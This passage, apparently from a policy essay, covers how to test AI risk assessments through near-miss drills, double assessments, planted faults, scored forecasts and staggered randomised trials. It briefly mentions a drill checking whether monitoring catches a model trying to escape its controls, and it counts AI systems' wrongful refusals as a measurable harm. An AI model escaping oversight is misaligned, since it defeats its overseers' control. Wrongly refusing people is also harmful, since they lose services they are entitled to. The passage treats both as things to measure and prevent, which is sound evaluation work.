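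The best-known evidence on safety cases comes from one that failed. Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The review also concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash. Both supporters and critics of safety cases can cite this, but it is one accident, and the conclusion that a better safety case would have prevented it is a judgement.

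### Rare catastrophes

People who work on catastrophic risk argue, with good reason, that nobody could carry out the outcome studies that others ask for. If 20 developers each run a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a new assessment method halves that chance, the expected rate falls from one catastrophe every 50 years to one every 100. No study could detect that difference, and nobody should want to wait for enough catastrophes to measure it.

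The reply is right about catastrophes, so the lack of outcome evidence doesn't count against assessing them, but it doesn't count in favour of any particular method either. A clean record is also weak evidence. If those 20 developers go three years without a catastrophe, each could still have an annual risk of nearly 5%, about fifty times the supposed figure.

Researchers can study the steps before a catastrophe, as nuclear and aviation regulators do when they investigate near misses. For example, a drill can test whether a developer's monitoring notices a model that tries to escape its controls, and whether staff respond to the alert. Such tests would miss routes to disaster that nobody has thought of, but a method that does badly on known routes is unlikely to do well on the others.

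The argument also doesn't apply to ordinary harms. Wrongful refusals, discrimination in hiring and invoice fraud happen often enough to count, so the main obstacle is that nobody has set up studies of them.

### Four studies that researchers could run

The simplest approach is to assess the same system twice. This shows whether assessors agree, and it can also be used to estimate how many risks they miss. Suppose one team finds 20 risks, another finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's risks. If it also found two-thirds of all the risks, there are about 30 in total. The two teams listed 25 between them, so both missed about five. The New York Comptroller did something similar by rechecking the 32 audits.

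That estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same faults, as they easily might when working from the same template. Planting faults avoids this problem because the organiser knows the right answer. An agency could add 20 known errors to a copy of its system and count how many the assessors catch. The Comptroller's test calls worked this way, and so did the three false probabilities that Murray and colleagues slipped into an expert's review. It is difficult to make planted faults as subtle as real ones.

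Assessors could also make forecasts that others score later. Suppose two assessors each estimate the chance that each of ten systems will cause a serious incident within a year, and two of the systems do. The first assessor gave every system a 20% chance. The second gave the two systems that had incidents 70% and the others 10%. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the average squared gap between each forecast and what happened (1 for an incident, 0 for none). The first assessor scores 0.16 and the second 0.026, where lower is better. The first assessor's forecasts were right on average but didn't distinguish the dangerous systems from the safe ones.

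Forecasts are harder to score when they lead an agency to prevent the harm. An agency told that harm is 70% likely may fix the system, which makes the assessor look wrong. Assessors should therefore give one probability for the system as it stands and another for the system with the proposed changes, and organisers should score whichever applies.

None of these three would show that assessments reduce harm. The best way to test that is to introduce a requirement in stages, in random order. Suppose a government wants 60 benefits offices to assess their AI systems, but has the staff to help only 20 a year. It draws lots to decide which go first. A year later, wrongful refusals have fallen from 200 to 120 per office at the first 20 offices. They have also fallen from 200 to 170 at the offices still waiting, because the developer has improved its model. The estimated effect of the assessments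 is therefore 50 fewer refusals per office, not 80.

An outside auditor, not the offices themselves, should recheck the same number of refusals at every office, because an office that has just done an assessment will probably look harder for its own errors and find more. A trial in two Norwegian hospitals tested the surgical checklist this way, with surgical departments starting to use it one after another in random order. Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, a much better result than Ontario's.

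New York delayed its hiring law twice for all employers, then applied it to all of them on the same day. If the city had started with a random half of employers, researchers could have compared the two halves. The EU's dates are also set by law, not at random, so a staggered trial there would need a government willing to apply the new duties to some of its own agencies early. But the EU's delay does give researchers until 2 December 2027 to measure how often high-risk systems wrongly refuse people before the duties begin. They can't collect that baseline afterwards.
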